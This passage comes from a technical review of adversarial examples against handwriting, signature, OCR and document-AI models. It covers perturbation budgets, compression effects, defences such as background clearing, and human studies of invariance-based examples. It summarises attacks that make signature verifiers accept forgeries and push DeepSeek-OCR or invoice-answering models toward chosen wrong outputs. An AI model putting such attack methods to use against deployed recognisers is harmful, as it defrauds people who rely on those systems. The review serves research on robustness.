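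These sizes also assume that the attacker has the system itself. When Hafemann and colleagues calculated the changes on their own copy of the feature network, trained on other people's signatures, Carlini and Wagner's method made the system reject only 7–9% of genuine signatures and accept no random forgeries.

### A second signature system

In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method* (2023), Guo, Li and colleagues attacked a different kind of verifier, which turns two signatures into lists of numbers and accepts them as a match if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. They tested standard L-infinity attacks at 0.05 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 and 77 grey levels.

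Most of these attacks got genuine signatures rejected nearly every time on at least one of two datasets. None got more than about 2% of forgeries accepted, and most got none accepted. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.3 made almost no difference to how many forgeries were accepted, so the size limit was not the reason so few got through.

Guo and colleagues blame the clean background, where any added noise stands out and disturbs the features the network extracts from the whole image. Confining the changes to the ink did not help to get forgeries accepted either. Their own attack has no fixed budget, but it penalises the total change from the forged signature it starts with. Over 50 rounds, it moves the image's features towards those of the genuine signature, copies the texture of the genuine writing and smooths out noise.

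That attack got 99.71% of forgeries accepted on the CEDAR dataset and 82.93% on a set of Bengali signatures. The researchers describe the changes as subtle, based on a figure with two pairs of images. They list as a limitation that the attacker needs a clear, high-quality copy of the genuine signature.

In both studies, getting a forgery accepted was harder than getting a genuine signature rejected. However, Carlini and Wagner's method got nearly every forgery accepted in the first study and none in the second. The systems differ, and Guo and colleagues had to adapt the method to a verifier that measures distances, so the gap may be due to the adaptation as much as the verifier. A size limit that protects one signature system may therefore not protect another.

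### Clearing the background again

A signature has a clear boundary between ink and paper, so a system can try to remove changes made to the background. Hafemann and colleagues ran Otsu's method again on the altered images and set every pixel below the new threshold to zero. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked against one of the two classifiers.

| Attack | Before clearing | After clearing |
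|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected, one-step attack | 100 | 88.5 |
| Genuine signature rejected, Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 18.4 |
| Skilled forgery accepted, Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 12.1 |
| Random forgery accepted, Carlini and Wagner | 98.9 | 0 |

Clearing faint background pixels works best against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes the smallest changes. That attack stops once the classifier gives the wrong answer by a set margin, so losing a few of those pixels is often enough to undo it. The one-step attack makes larger changes than necessary, and enough of them remain, on the strokes or above the threshold, to keep the classifier wrong.

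Training the feature network to resist attacks, with the method of Mądry and colleagues, raised the RMSE needed for rejection from about 1.3 to 3.2 grey levels, and for acceptance of a random forgery from about 6 to 10.8. But 77% of the rejection attacks then survived clearing, compared with 18.4% on the ordinary network, and the figure for random forgeries rose from 0 to 45.4%. The larger changes are probably harder to wipe away, though they should also be easier to see if a person checks the image.

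The researchers do not consider clearing to be a robust defence. An attacker who knows the threshold can leave the background at zero except for pixels bright enough to pass. This would put fewer, stronger marks on the paper, which at some point would look like ink.

### Rounding, saving and compression

An attack that needs an average change of 0.7 or 1.4 grey levels may fail once the image is saved, because rounding to whole grey levels removes any change of less than half a level.

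Whether a small perturbation survives rounding therefore depends on how evenly it is spread. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount. On the line assumed above, a relative size of 0.002 means 0.44 grey levels per pixel, and rounding removes the whole perturbation. At 0.003 the change is 0.66 grey levels, which rounds up to 1, so the perturbation survives and grows by about half. The cut-off is about 0.0023, and saving the image with ordinary rounding would undo any FGSM success that Beerens and Higham found below that size.

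Carlini and Wagner's method spreads its changes unevenly. If a perturbation with an RMSE of 0.22 grey levels affects only a tenth of the pixels, each of those changes by about 0.7, which survives rounding to whole grey levels. Pixels that change by less than half a level return to their old values. Rounding therefore leaves a cruder version of the perturbation, which has to be tested to find out whether it still works. Beerens and Higham describe no such test, so their success rates apply to images held in memory as decimals.

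Hafemann and colleagues also allowed decimal pixel values in their attacks, but they point to Carlini and Wagner's method for repairing an attack after rounding, which adjusts one pixel at a time. The method takes much more computing, though they note that it had worked on every image. They used whole grey levels for the examples in two of their figures.

One of their results shows what can go wrong without this step. Besides SigNet, they attacked a verifier with hand-designed features, which compare each pixel with its eight neighbours. For one classifier, an attack that needs only the system's decisions got every genuine signature rejected with an average RMSE of 10⁻⁹, a billionth of a grey level. No image file could store a change that small. On a cleared background each pixel exactly equals its neighbours, so even the tiniest rise probably breaks the tie and changes the features. When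 they cleared the background again, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.

JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. The steps are mostly larger for fine patterns, because people hardly see those patterns.

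On blank paper, a perturbation that raises and lowers alternate pixels by one grey level, like a chessboard, falls mostly into JPEG's finest pattern, with a strength of about 6.6. With the example table in the JPEG standard, the rounding step for that pattern is 50 at a quality setting of 75, so 6.6 rounds to 0 and the perturbation disappears. At quality 95 the step is 10, so 6.6 rounds up to 10 and the perturbation grows from one grey level to about two in the middle of each block.

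Compression can push an adversarial change over its budget as well as remove it. In their attack on DeepSeek-OCR, Sun and colleagues limited the change to each pixel before compression, then saved every page at quality 95. Because the largest difference can exceed the limit after compression, they measured it before and after and specified which figure they were reporting.

Their budget was also larger than the changes in the TrOCR and signature studies. They planned tests at 4, 8 and 16 grey levels under L-infinity and ran the pilot at 8, on mostly printed pages. Paired noisy copies guide the attack, and the noise had to be strong enough to survive rounding and compression. Otherwise both copies would give the same transcription. The attack program could submit a page at most 181 times.

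An attack counted as a success only if it cut the similarity between the new transcription and the original to 0.05 or less, where 1 means identical. No attack on the nine pages in the formal pilot reached that threshold. The strongest result came from a demonstration page outside the pilot, where the same passage repeated many times, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057. On another demonstration page, the program was supposed to make the model output a chosen phrase. The phrase never appeared, though the transcription shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151. In the targeted tests on Chinese pages, the transcription did not change at all.

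The attacker in these failed attempts saw only the output text. Nobody has reported what an attacker with full access could do to the same model under the same compression, so the failures do not show that 8 grey levels are too few. It is also unclear whether people would notice changes of 8 grey levels, because Sun and colleagues found the pages visually close to the originals but list the lack of a test with people among their limitations.

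Rounding does little to stop an attacker who has full access and a larger budget. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two models that answer questions about invoices. They rounded the image to whole grey levels after every step, saved it, and loaded it into an unmodified copy of the model. With an L-infinity budget of 8 grey levels, they made one model give a chosen wrong answer almost every time. With 32 grey levels, they succeeded nearly 80% of the time on the other.

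They call both changes visually imperceptible but did not test this on readers. The claim is hard to accept for a change of 32 grey levels on an invoice. White paper can only get darker, and on a typical display a pixel 32 levels below white gives off about a quarter less light. Only a very fine-grained pattern could partly hide that difference.

### Arabic characters

El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four small networks of the kind that run on phones. They used two sets of handwritten characters, one with images of 32 by 32 pixels and the other 77 by 95. Their five attacks were random noise, square patches, Pixle (which rearranges pixels within the image), FGSM and PGD. They calculated the FGSM and PGD changes on a fifth network and then tried them on the other four.

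Pixle was the most effective attack, succeeding at least 94% of the time in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the SqueezeNet network on the 32 by 32 images, where it succeeded only 11% of the time. The researchers conclude that the attacks keep the structure of the characters, "rendering them almost imperceptible to the human eye".

The paper does not give enough information to check this. El Khayati and colleagues report no ε for FGSM, PGD or the square patches, no strength for the random noise, and no count of the pixels that Pixle moved. They also describe no test with human readers. The fact that a character keeps its structure suggests at most that the change is meaning-preserving, and such a change can still be visible.

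The random noise results suggest that at least some changes were large. On the 32 by 32 images, noise cut the accuracy of two networks from about 95% to 3.5% and 3.6%. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so always answering with the same letter would score about 3.6%. Random noise usually does much less harm than an attack of the same size, so either the noise was strong enough to see or these networks were unusually fragile. We can't tell which without the missing numbers.

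In *TopoReformer* (2025), Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues tested a defence on the more familiar characters of MNIST and EMNIST. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method and one that disguises its changes as a watermark. The paper also describes changes to text images as seemingly invisible to people, although budgets on MNIST usually allow easily visible changes.

### Pen movements instead of pixels

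A tablet records handwriting as a sequence of pen positions, so a norm on this data measures changes in position rather than in pixel values. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026), Tamura, Iwana and Lee attacked networks that read single characters from such sequences, with 50 points for each Latin letter or digit. They scaled the coordinates to between −1 and 1 and used an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

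Since the character spans 2 units, each point can move by up to 5% of its width and 5% of its height. Even shifts this small can make a smooth stroke jagged, because neighbouring points can move in opposite directions. Characters altered by attacks such as FGSM and PGD showed visible jitter when the researchers drew them. They note that a pen stroke has none of the texture that helps to hide noise in photographs.

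Their own attack edits the sequence of points without moving existing ones. At each step it deletes the point that matters most to the network's answer and inserts a new one halfway between the two neighbouring points that matter least. The drawn shape changes little because the new point lies on the existing line. On digits, this cut the attacked network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. PGD cut it further, to 12.4%. On a network of another type, however, accuracy was 92.0% under PGD and 68.8% with the edited sequences.

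Tamura and colleagues drew the digits as images of 64 by 64 pixels and measured an average L2 distance of 14.3 between the original and edited versions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance is about seven times the usual L2 budget of 2 for MNIST and corresponds to an RMSE of about 57 grey levels. The researchers still judge that the edits preserve the visual structure of the writing. Shifting thin black strokes by a pixel produces a large L2 norm, as in the earlier example of a shifted scan. The researchers leave it to future work to test how natural the characters look to readers.

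### The sizes side by side

The table gives the main sizes in each study. The L-infinity budgets and the RMSE figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Norm and scale | Resolution | Size | Who judged visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beerens and Higham, lines | Relative L2, 0 to 1 | IAM lines, which TrOCR resizes to 384 by 384 | 0.003, or about 0.7 grey levels RMSE | The authors, from figures |
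| Hafemann and colleagues, signatures | RMSE, 0 to 255 | 150 by 220 | About 1.4 for rejection, 6 for acceptance | The authors, from figures |
| Guo and colleagues, signatures | L-infinity, 0 to 1 | Not given | 0.05 and 0.3; no limit for their own attack | The authors, from figures |
| El Khayati and colleagues, characters | Not given | 32 by 32 and 77 by 95 | Not given | The authors, without a stated method |
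| Tamura and colleagues, pen movements | L-infinity on coordinates, −1 to 1 | 50 points per Latin character | 0.1, or 5% of the width | The authors, from drawings and similarity scores |
| Sun and colleagues, mostly printed pages | L-infinity, grey levels | Whole pages | 8 | The authors, from examples |
| Pintore and colleagues, invoices | L-infinity, grey levels | Whole pages | 8 and 32 | The authors |

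Studies use larger budgets when the changes don't need to be invisible. *AIRRI* (2026), which aims for text that people can read but machines cannot, tests budgets from 8 to 64 grey levels on images of text. At 64, the strongest attack pushed the share of wrong words in the targeted part of the image above 70% for all three recognition programs. At 8, GOT-OCR already had a character error rate of about 19%, compared with roughly 4–6% for the other two.

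Fooling TrOCR or getting a signature rejected takes much less change per pixel than fooling an MNIST classifier. In tests by Schott and colleagues, an L2 norm of 1.1, or an RMSE of about 10 grey levels, was enough to fool an ordinary network on half of the digits. By comparison, the RMSE was 0.7 grey levels for a line given to TrOCR and 1.4 for a signature. The larger images probably explain part of the gap, since an attacker can combine small changes to many more pixels. But the tasks, networks and measures of success also differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributes.

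Judgements of visibility are even harder to compare. Hafemann and colleagues could see noise with an RMSE of about 10 grey levels in a signature, while Pintore and colleagues describe changes of up to 32 levels per pixel as imperceptible.

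## When a change within the budget alters what the text says

Whether people can see a change matters less if they still read the same text, and tests with a norm budget assume they do. Researchers keep the original label for every altered image within the budget and count any other answer as an error. If an altered 3 now looks like a 5 to people, the test still counts 3 as correct and 5 as an error.

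### The reading changes and the answer does not

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image that people read differently from the original but that the network classifies the same way. They made extreme examples with networks that can run backwards, from output to image. Such a network turns an MNIST digit into a list of numbers. Ten of them are the scores for the ten possible digits, and the rest don't affect its answer. They combined the ten scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the same scores as the first.

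They set no limit on the size of the change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added one, because without it the attack is trivial. An attacker who wants an image that the network classifies as an 8 and people do not could pick an ordinary digit that the network already misclassifies as an 8.

Write f(x) for the network's answer and O(x) for the label that people give the image. For a digit x that the network classifies correctly, an altered image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if

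- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget
- f(x*) = f(x), so the network's answer stays the same
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still read x* as some digit

An image is an ordinary adversarial example if a change within the budget makes the network give a different answer. This definition leaves out O, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters how people read the text.

A classifier that gives every image the same answer resists all ordinary attacks, because no change to an image can alter that answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show that resistance alone proves little. The network that collapsed when Sharma and Chen retrained it at a budget of 0.4 came close to being such a classifier.

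Binarisation gives a more realistic example. If the strokes that would turn a 1 into a 4 are added at a pixel value of 0.45, people see a 4 with some pale strokes. A network that first thresholds the image at 0.5 removes the added strokes and still classifies the image as a 1. The 2019 paper shows pairs of this kind, which look quite different to people but become identical after thresholding.

The same paper tests a simple classifier on an artificial problem with 500 coordinates, where the task is to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it. The classifier ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can shift some of an outer point's length into those ten, and the classifier then places the point on the inner sphere although it is still on the outer one. An attacker can also lengthen an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and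 the classifier still places it on the inner one. Ordinary attacks worked only on outer points and invariance attacks only on inner ones, so testing with one kind alone would have missed the other kind of error.

### No budget fits

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all the images that people read the same way than to any image that people read differently. Norms on pixels fail this condition. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turned an MNIST 3 into a 5. Shifting the original 3 sideways by one pixel changes at least 40 pixels if the 3 fills the 20 rows of its box, because in every row the pixel where the ink begins and the one just past its end both change. Under L0, the 5 is therefore closer to the original 3 than the shifted 3 is.

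Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read a different digit in x. For this 3, it is at most 20 pixels. Consider three budgets:

- With 15 pixels, a network can pass every test and still misread the shifted 3, which no person would.
- With 25 pixels, the budget includes the 5, and the network passes only if it answers 3.
- With enough pixels to include the shifted 3, the budget includes the 5 as well.

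A budget smaller than ε* leaves harmless changes untested, and a larger one requires the classifier to give wrong answers. Finding a better distance would be hard, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A single ε for a whole dataset adds to the difficulty because ε* varies from digit to digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

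### Forty people read the altered digits

To find out how often standard budgets include a change of meaning, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 random MNIST test digits. Their L0 method starts from real digits of other classes:

1. Take the training digits with a different label, leaving out the least typical fifth.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Pick the version that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
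3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the scale, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters into the original. With three clusters there are eight combinations.
5. Use a network trained to generate digits to score how plausible each result is, and keep the best.

An 8 and the nearest 3 may differ in three places, but only the gap on the left determines which digit it is. The last steps leave out the other differences, which halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

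The L-infinity method is simpler. For each digit, the researchers chose target digits it could plausibly become, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. The program then moved each pixel towards the target by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Each of the 40 judges labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All the judges who saw them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges chose the same new label.

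| Digits | Share that people read differently |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The L0 counts in the text contain an error, because 55 digits that changed, 34 that did not and 18 without agreement add up to 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper, which reports an earlier version of the study, gives 48, 34 and 18. For L-infinity at 0.3 it gives 14 changed and 74 unchanged, but its table still has 55% for L0 and 21% for L-infinity. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common label changed, a rule both papers use elsewhere. With the 70% rule, the shares would be about 48% and 14%.

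The judges also gave only 2,000 answers on roughly 400 altered images, or about five per image if they saw all the images equally often. One judge could therefore decide whether a digit counted as changed, although this hardly affects a result as large as 88%.

Contrast can explain the jump from 26% to 88% for digits altered by hand. At a budget of 0.3, full ink differs from any new stroke by at least 0.4. At 0.4, the gap can shrink to 0.2, or 51 grey levels, and people start to read the new strokes as part of the digit. The argument for 0.3, that people can still tell ink from paper, therefore holds for most digits but fails for between one in seven and one in four.

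These shares are probably underestimates of how many digits can change. At 0.4, the automated method was much less successful than a person using an image editor, and a more patient person might have done better at 0.3 too.

### Resistant networks on the changed digits

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six networks on the digits that people read differently. For each norm, the table compares how often, as a percentage, each network kept the original, correct answer under an ordinary attack with how often it matched people on the changed digits.

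| Network | Correct under L0 attack, 25 pixels | Matches people, L0 | Correct under L-infinity attack, 0.3 | Matches people, L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 80 | 0 | 33 |
| Built to resist L0 changes | 45 | 38 | 8 | 19 |
| Schott and colleagues, plain | 43 | 58 | 8 | 14 |
| Schott and colleagues, binarised | 63 | 47 | 77 | 0 |
| Trained with PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | 0 | 56 | 92 | 0 |
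| Trained with PGD, L2 2 | 40 | 27 | 1 | 5 |

The two networks that best resist L-infinity attacks at 0.3 did not match people on any of the 21 changed digits. With a sample this small, 5% is one digit and 33% is seven.

The comparison with an undefended network is also less certain than it looks, because it may depend a good deal on which undefended network the researchers pick. In the 2019 paper, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 digits and none of the L-infinity ones, which was no better than some of the defended networks.

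Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by training networks of the same design with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network matched people. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under PGD at 0.3, so its resistance did not extend beyond its training budget. It still did worse than an undefended network on digits that people read differently after changes of 0.3 or more.

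Their network, trained at 0.4 but against a weaker attack at first, was 90% accurate under PGD at that budget, where Sharma and Chen's network had collapsed. Successful training therefore doesn't show that the budget is small enough for people to read the digits as before.

### A correct proof and a wrong label

The problem is clearest when there is a mathematical proof that no change to a digit within the budget can alter the network's answer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) adds a tighter calculation to interval bound propagation, so that more digits have such a proof. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the best networks lacked one for only 12–13% of the MNIST test digits.

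Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these networks, which had a proof for 87% of the digits. On their 100 automatically generated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time and matched the human judges 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the judges 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

The figures closely match the human results. People read a different digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so they still saw the original in 63% and 12%. The network nearly always kept its answer, so it agreed with people almost only when they still saw the original digit.

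For 87% of the test digits x, with original label y, the proof shows that

f(x′) = y for every image x′ with L-infinity(x′ − x) ≤ 0.4

This is correct, and Tramèr and colleagues do not dispute it. But a claim of 87% accuracy under attack holds only if y is still the right label for x′, and people's answers show that it often is not. The proof also covers these altered digits, so it guarantees wrong answers for them.

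If the 50 digits altered by hand are typical, the two percentages imply that at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the test digits have both a proof and an image within the budget that people read differently. The network is certain to misread that image for each of those digits, and no ordinary attack would count the mistake.

The problem affects far fewer digits at the usual budget of 0.3 than at 0.4, which is a good reason to avoid 0.4. But certified accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters which digit the image shows, and at 0.3 that assumption still fails for some digits.

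### Why ordinary test digits hide the problem

Although these networks ignore meaningful changes, they are nearly as accurate on ordinary digits as undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST dataset. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so images like the altered ones rarely occur in it.

A cleaned-up dataset also contains clues that would not work on handwriting in general. In MNIST, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and an L-infinity change of 0.4 rarely affects this count. The count is probably a very poor clue across all the ways people write digits.

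A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how training finds such clues. Suppose the true label depends on one feature, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, either +1 or −1, has little to do with the label in general but nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. A network trained to resist that attacker does best by ignoring the first feature and relying on the second. It will still be accurate on the test data, where the two signs also nearly always match.

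### Repairs

If coincidences in the data cause the problem, removing them should help. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by slightly rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the PGD changes. The networks then matched people more often on the digits altered at a budget of 0.4. Resisting large budgets also became harder, as expected if some of the altered digits really have a new label. But networks trained this way at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

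Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added edited digits to the training data. They made 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' program and asked ten people to label them. For comparison, they trained on another 500 from the program that kept the labels of the original digits. They tested on 100 digits that people had edited by hand.

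| Training | Clean digits | PGD at 0.3 | Hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then edited digits with the program's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD, then edited digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and edited digits with people's labels, together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the program's labels made the network much worse, probably because people read some of the edited digits as different digits. Training on the old label then teaches the network to ignore the edits that changed the reading. Training on both kinds of image is the best compromise, though the network still recognizes hand-edited digits less well than one with ordinary training. Rauter and colleagues report better figures, 87% and 76%, for a network from an earlier point in the same training run. They picked that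 point after seeing the results, so those figures are probably too high. They also used one small network and only 100 test images for each attack.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, suggest giving each training image its own budget of at most half the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A 1 that looks a lot like a 7 would get a smaller budget than a round 0. They prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example still learns correctly when researchers add altered images within these budgets to the training data. They also construct a case where a fixed budget, even slightly too large, makes the most accurate classifier and the most resistant one disagree on half of the data.

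In a handwriting dataset, the nearest example of another digit may be much further away than the nearest one somebody could write. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the other digit to fit, then halved the size of their L0 changes by leaving out irrelevant differences. A change of half the distance to the nearest training example may therefore still be enough to alter what people read.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the usual definition of an error because it requires a network to give the same answer for every image near the original. They call this "an overcorrection towards smoothness" and would have the network's answer vary as the true label does. Applying this to handwriting again depends on knowing what people would read in images that nobody has labelled.

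### Would smaller budgets solve it?

The usual budget for photographs is much smaller, 8 grey levels under L-infinity, and many researchers have assumed that changes within it never alter what people see. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) make that assumption for the small CIFAR10 photographs, but not at 16 grey levels, where an altered frog can look partly like a deer. At that larger budget, they train the network differently on images that should keep their label and images that may not. No person labels the altered images, and the program uses the network's own answer instead.

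In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the smaller budget, 8 grey levels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test photographs under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those altered images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

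A network whose answers match what people see thus gets a lower score. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small and the judges knew its purpose, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a conventional budget is safe just because it is small.

The same problem arises outside images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies classifiers for items in a network, where the budget limits how many links can be added or removed. The data were artificial, so the true labels followed from a formula. In one setting with a generous budget, permitted changes could alter the true label of 99.4% of the items.

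Most researchers still use a fixed label. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) says the definition that combines a norm with an unchanged label is widely accepted, and the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of what robustness means. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes both 8/255 and 0.3 as commonly used budgets.

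### Joined handwriting

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on handwritten lines. Tramèr and colleagues expect similar trouble in any images where small objects matter, because a small L2 change is enough to cover one up. Letters, dots and crossbars are very small compared with a line of writing.

Take the line assumed earlier, with paper at grey level 230 and ink at 50, and suppose it measures 1,920 by 120 pixels. A decimal point of 6 by 6 pixels changes 36 pixels by 180 grey levels, so the RMSE is

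180 × √(36 / 230,400) = 2.25 grey levels

The relative L2 size is 2.25 / 219, or about 0.010, almost exactly the largest size in Beerens and Higham's tests on TrOCR. At 0.003, the typical size of their successful targeted changes, an attacker could still draw a dot 53 grey levels darker than the paper. Many readers would probably see it and read 15 as 1.5. A full-ink crossbar 30 pixels long, which turns an "l" into a "t", has a relative size of about 0.023. These budgets look tiny because they average over the whole line, but an attacker who wants to change the meaning can concentrate the whole change in one place.

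The mismatch is worse for longer lines. A limit on relative size or RMSE allows an L2 norm that grows with the square root of the number of pixels, but the crossbar stays the same size. The smallest change that alters a line's meaning is also no larger than the change needed for the letter that is easiest to alter, so adding letters can only reduce it.

A small L-infinity budget is safer here. With a budget of 8 grey levels, an attacker can add a stroke no darker than 222 to this paper, which few people would read as writing. With the MNIST budget of 0.3, the attacker could add a stroke at about 154, roughly as dark as the pencil in the earlier example.

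This does not mean that current recognisers make invariance errors of the kind Tramèr and colleagues found. Altering an image by less than one grey level can change TrOCR's output, so the model is far from too insensitive. The risk would grow if researchers trained recognisers to resist changes within large budgets. A recogniser could also ignore a real stroke because its decoder uses the preceding text as well as the image, and may output the expected word whether or not someone has crossed the "l".

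A human study would also be harder to run on joined writing. Nearly all of Tramèr and colleagues' judges agreed about every clean digit, which made changes of label easy to spot. Readers may disagree about whether a hurried letter is an "n" or a "u" before anyone alters the image.

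## Limits shaped to the page: ink, stroke edges and watermarks

A norm measures how much an image changes but not where on the page. A change of ten grey levels counts the same on blank paper as on a stroke, although people will usually notice it first on the paper. Some researchers therefore limit which pixels an attack may change, often in addition to limiting the norm. They choose pixels where people already expect some irregularity, such as uneven ink, rough stroke edges or a watermark.

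Limits shaped to the page are still less common than a norm alone. In their August 2026 attack on DeepSeek-OCR, Sun and colleagues capped the change to each pixel and relied on the small budget to make the page look unchanged to a human reader.

### Changing only the ink

Beerens and Higham give every pixel its own limit:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε · fᵢ

The list f has one number for each pixel, fixed before the attack, and ε is a single number for the whole image. A pixel cannot change if its fᵢ is zero. In the experiments, f is the image itself, so ε limits each pixel's change to a fraction of its own value. With ε = 0.2, an MNIST pixel of full ink can fall from 1 to 0.8, a grey pixel at 0.4 can move between 0.32 and 0.48, and a blank pixel stays at 0.

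Any change that obeys this rule also obeys two ordinary budgets. Pixel values never exceed 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε, and the L-infinity norm is at most ε. The relative L2 size is at most ε as well:

L2(δ) = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ √(Σ ε² xᵢ²) = ε · L2(x)

For a typical MNIST digit, with an L2 norm of 9.4, an ε of 0.2 keeps the L2 norm of the change below 1.9. The change is then within the usual budgets of 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity, but those budgets also allow a haze on the paper.

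Beerens and Higham look for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen wrong digit. In each round, their program approximates the network by a linear function around the current image, calculates the smallest total change that would give the wrong digit the highest score, and moves a tenth of the way there. After 30 rounds, it tries larger and larger multiples of the result and keeps the first one that fools the network.

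One version of the attack minimises the largest percentage change in any pixel. The other minimises the L2 norm of the change and uses f only to protect the background.

Suppose a digit has 100 pixels of full ink, and lightening any of them helps the attack. Ten of these pixels have a gradient of 4, the other ninety have a gradient of 0.5, and the attack needs a total gain of 17.

| Version | Ten influential pixels | Ninety others | L2 norm |
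|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest percentage | 0.20 each (51 grey levels) | 0.20 each (51 grey levels) | 2.0 |
| Smallest L2 norm | 0.37 each (95 grey levels) | 0.05 each (12 grey levels) | 1.3 |

Minimising the largest percentage change in any pixel turns the whole digit grey, because once one pixel has changed by 20%, changing the others by 20% doesn't increase the maximum. In Beerens and Higham's results, large areas of black ink became noticeably grey. The L2 version made a few pale patches and left most of the stroke nearly unchanged, and they found those changes less obvious.

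The L2 version, however, does not cap the percentage, so any pixel with some ink in it can turn completely white, and a pale grey pixel at the edge of a stroke can turn black. It keeps the background clean but no longer limits each pixel's change to ε.

Beerens and Higham compared the attacks on 100 MNIST digits, targeting all nine wrong answers for each. Measured by relative L2 size, the attack that could also change the background needed the smallest changes. The ink-only L2 version needed larger ones, and the version that minimises the largest percentage change did quite poorly. This order is to be expected, since an attacker who may change every pixel can choose to change only the ink.

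Ranked by norm, the unrestricted attack would therefore be the least visible, but Beerens and Higham judged the opposite from the images. The unrestricted attack left a dirty, smudged background, while the ink-only L2 version looked like a slight fault in ink flow or pen pressure.

The rule aims for changes that don't look suspicious. Anyone who compares the blotchy digit with the original will probably see the difference, but blots are common in handwriting. Beerens and Higham note that line quality, line continuity and pen control are among 21 features that handwriting experts use to tell writers apart. This supports their claim that the changes would look unsuspicious to a bank clerk. The claim is weaker for a forensic examiner, who studies exactly those features and may wonder why a steady writer's pen failed in the middle of a 7. Beerens and Higham did not test the images on either kind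 of reader.

### Taking ink away can change the digit

People may read a different digit even when the background stays clean. An attack that can only change existing strokes mostly removes ink, which turns some digits into others.

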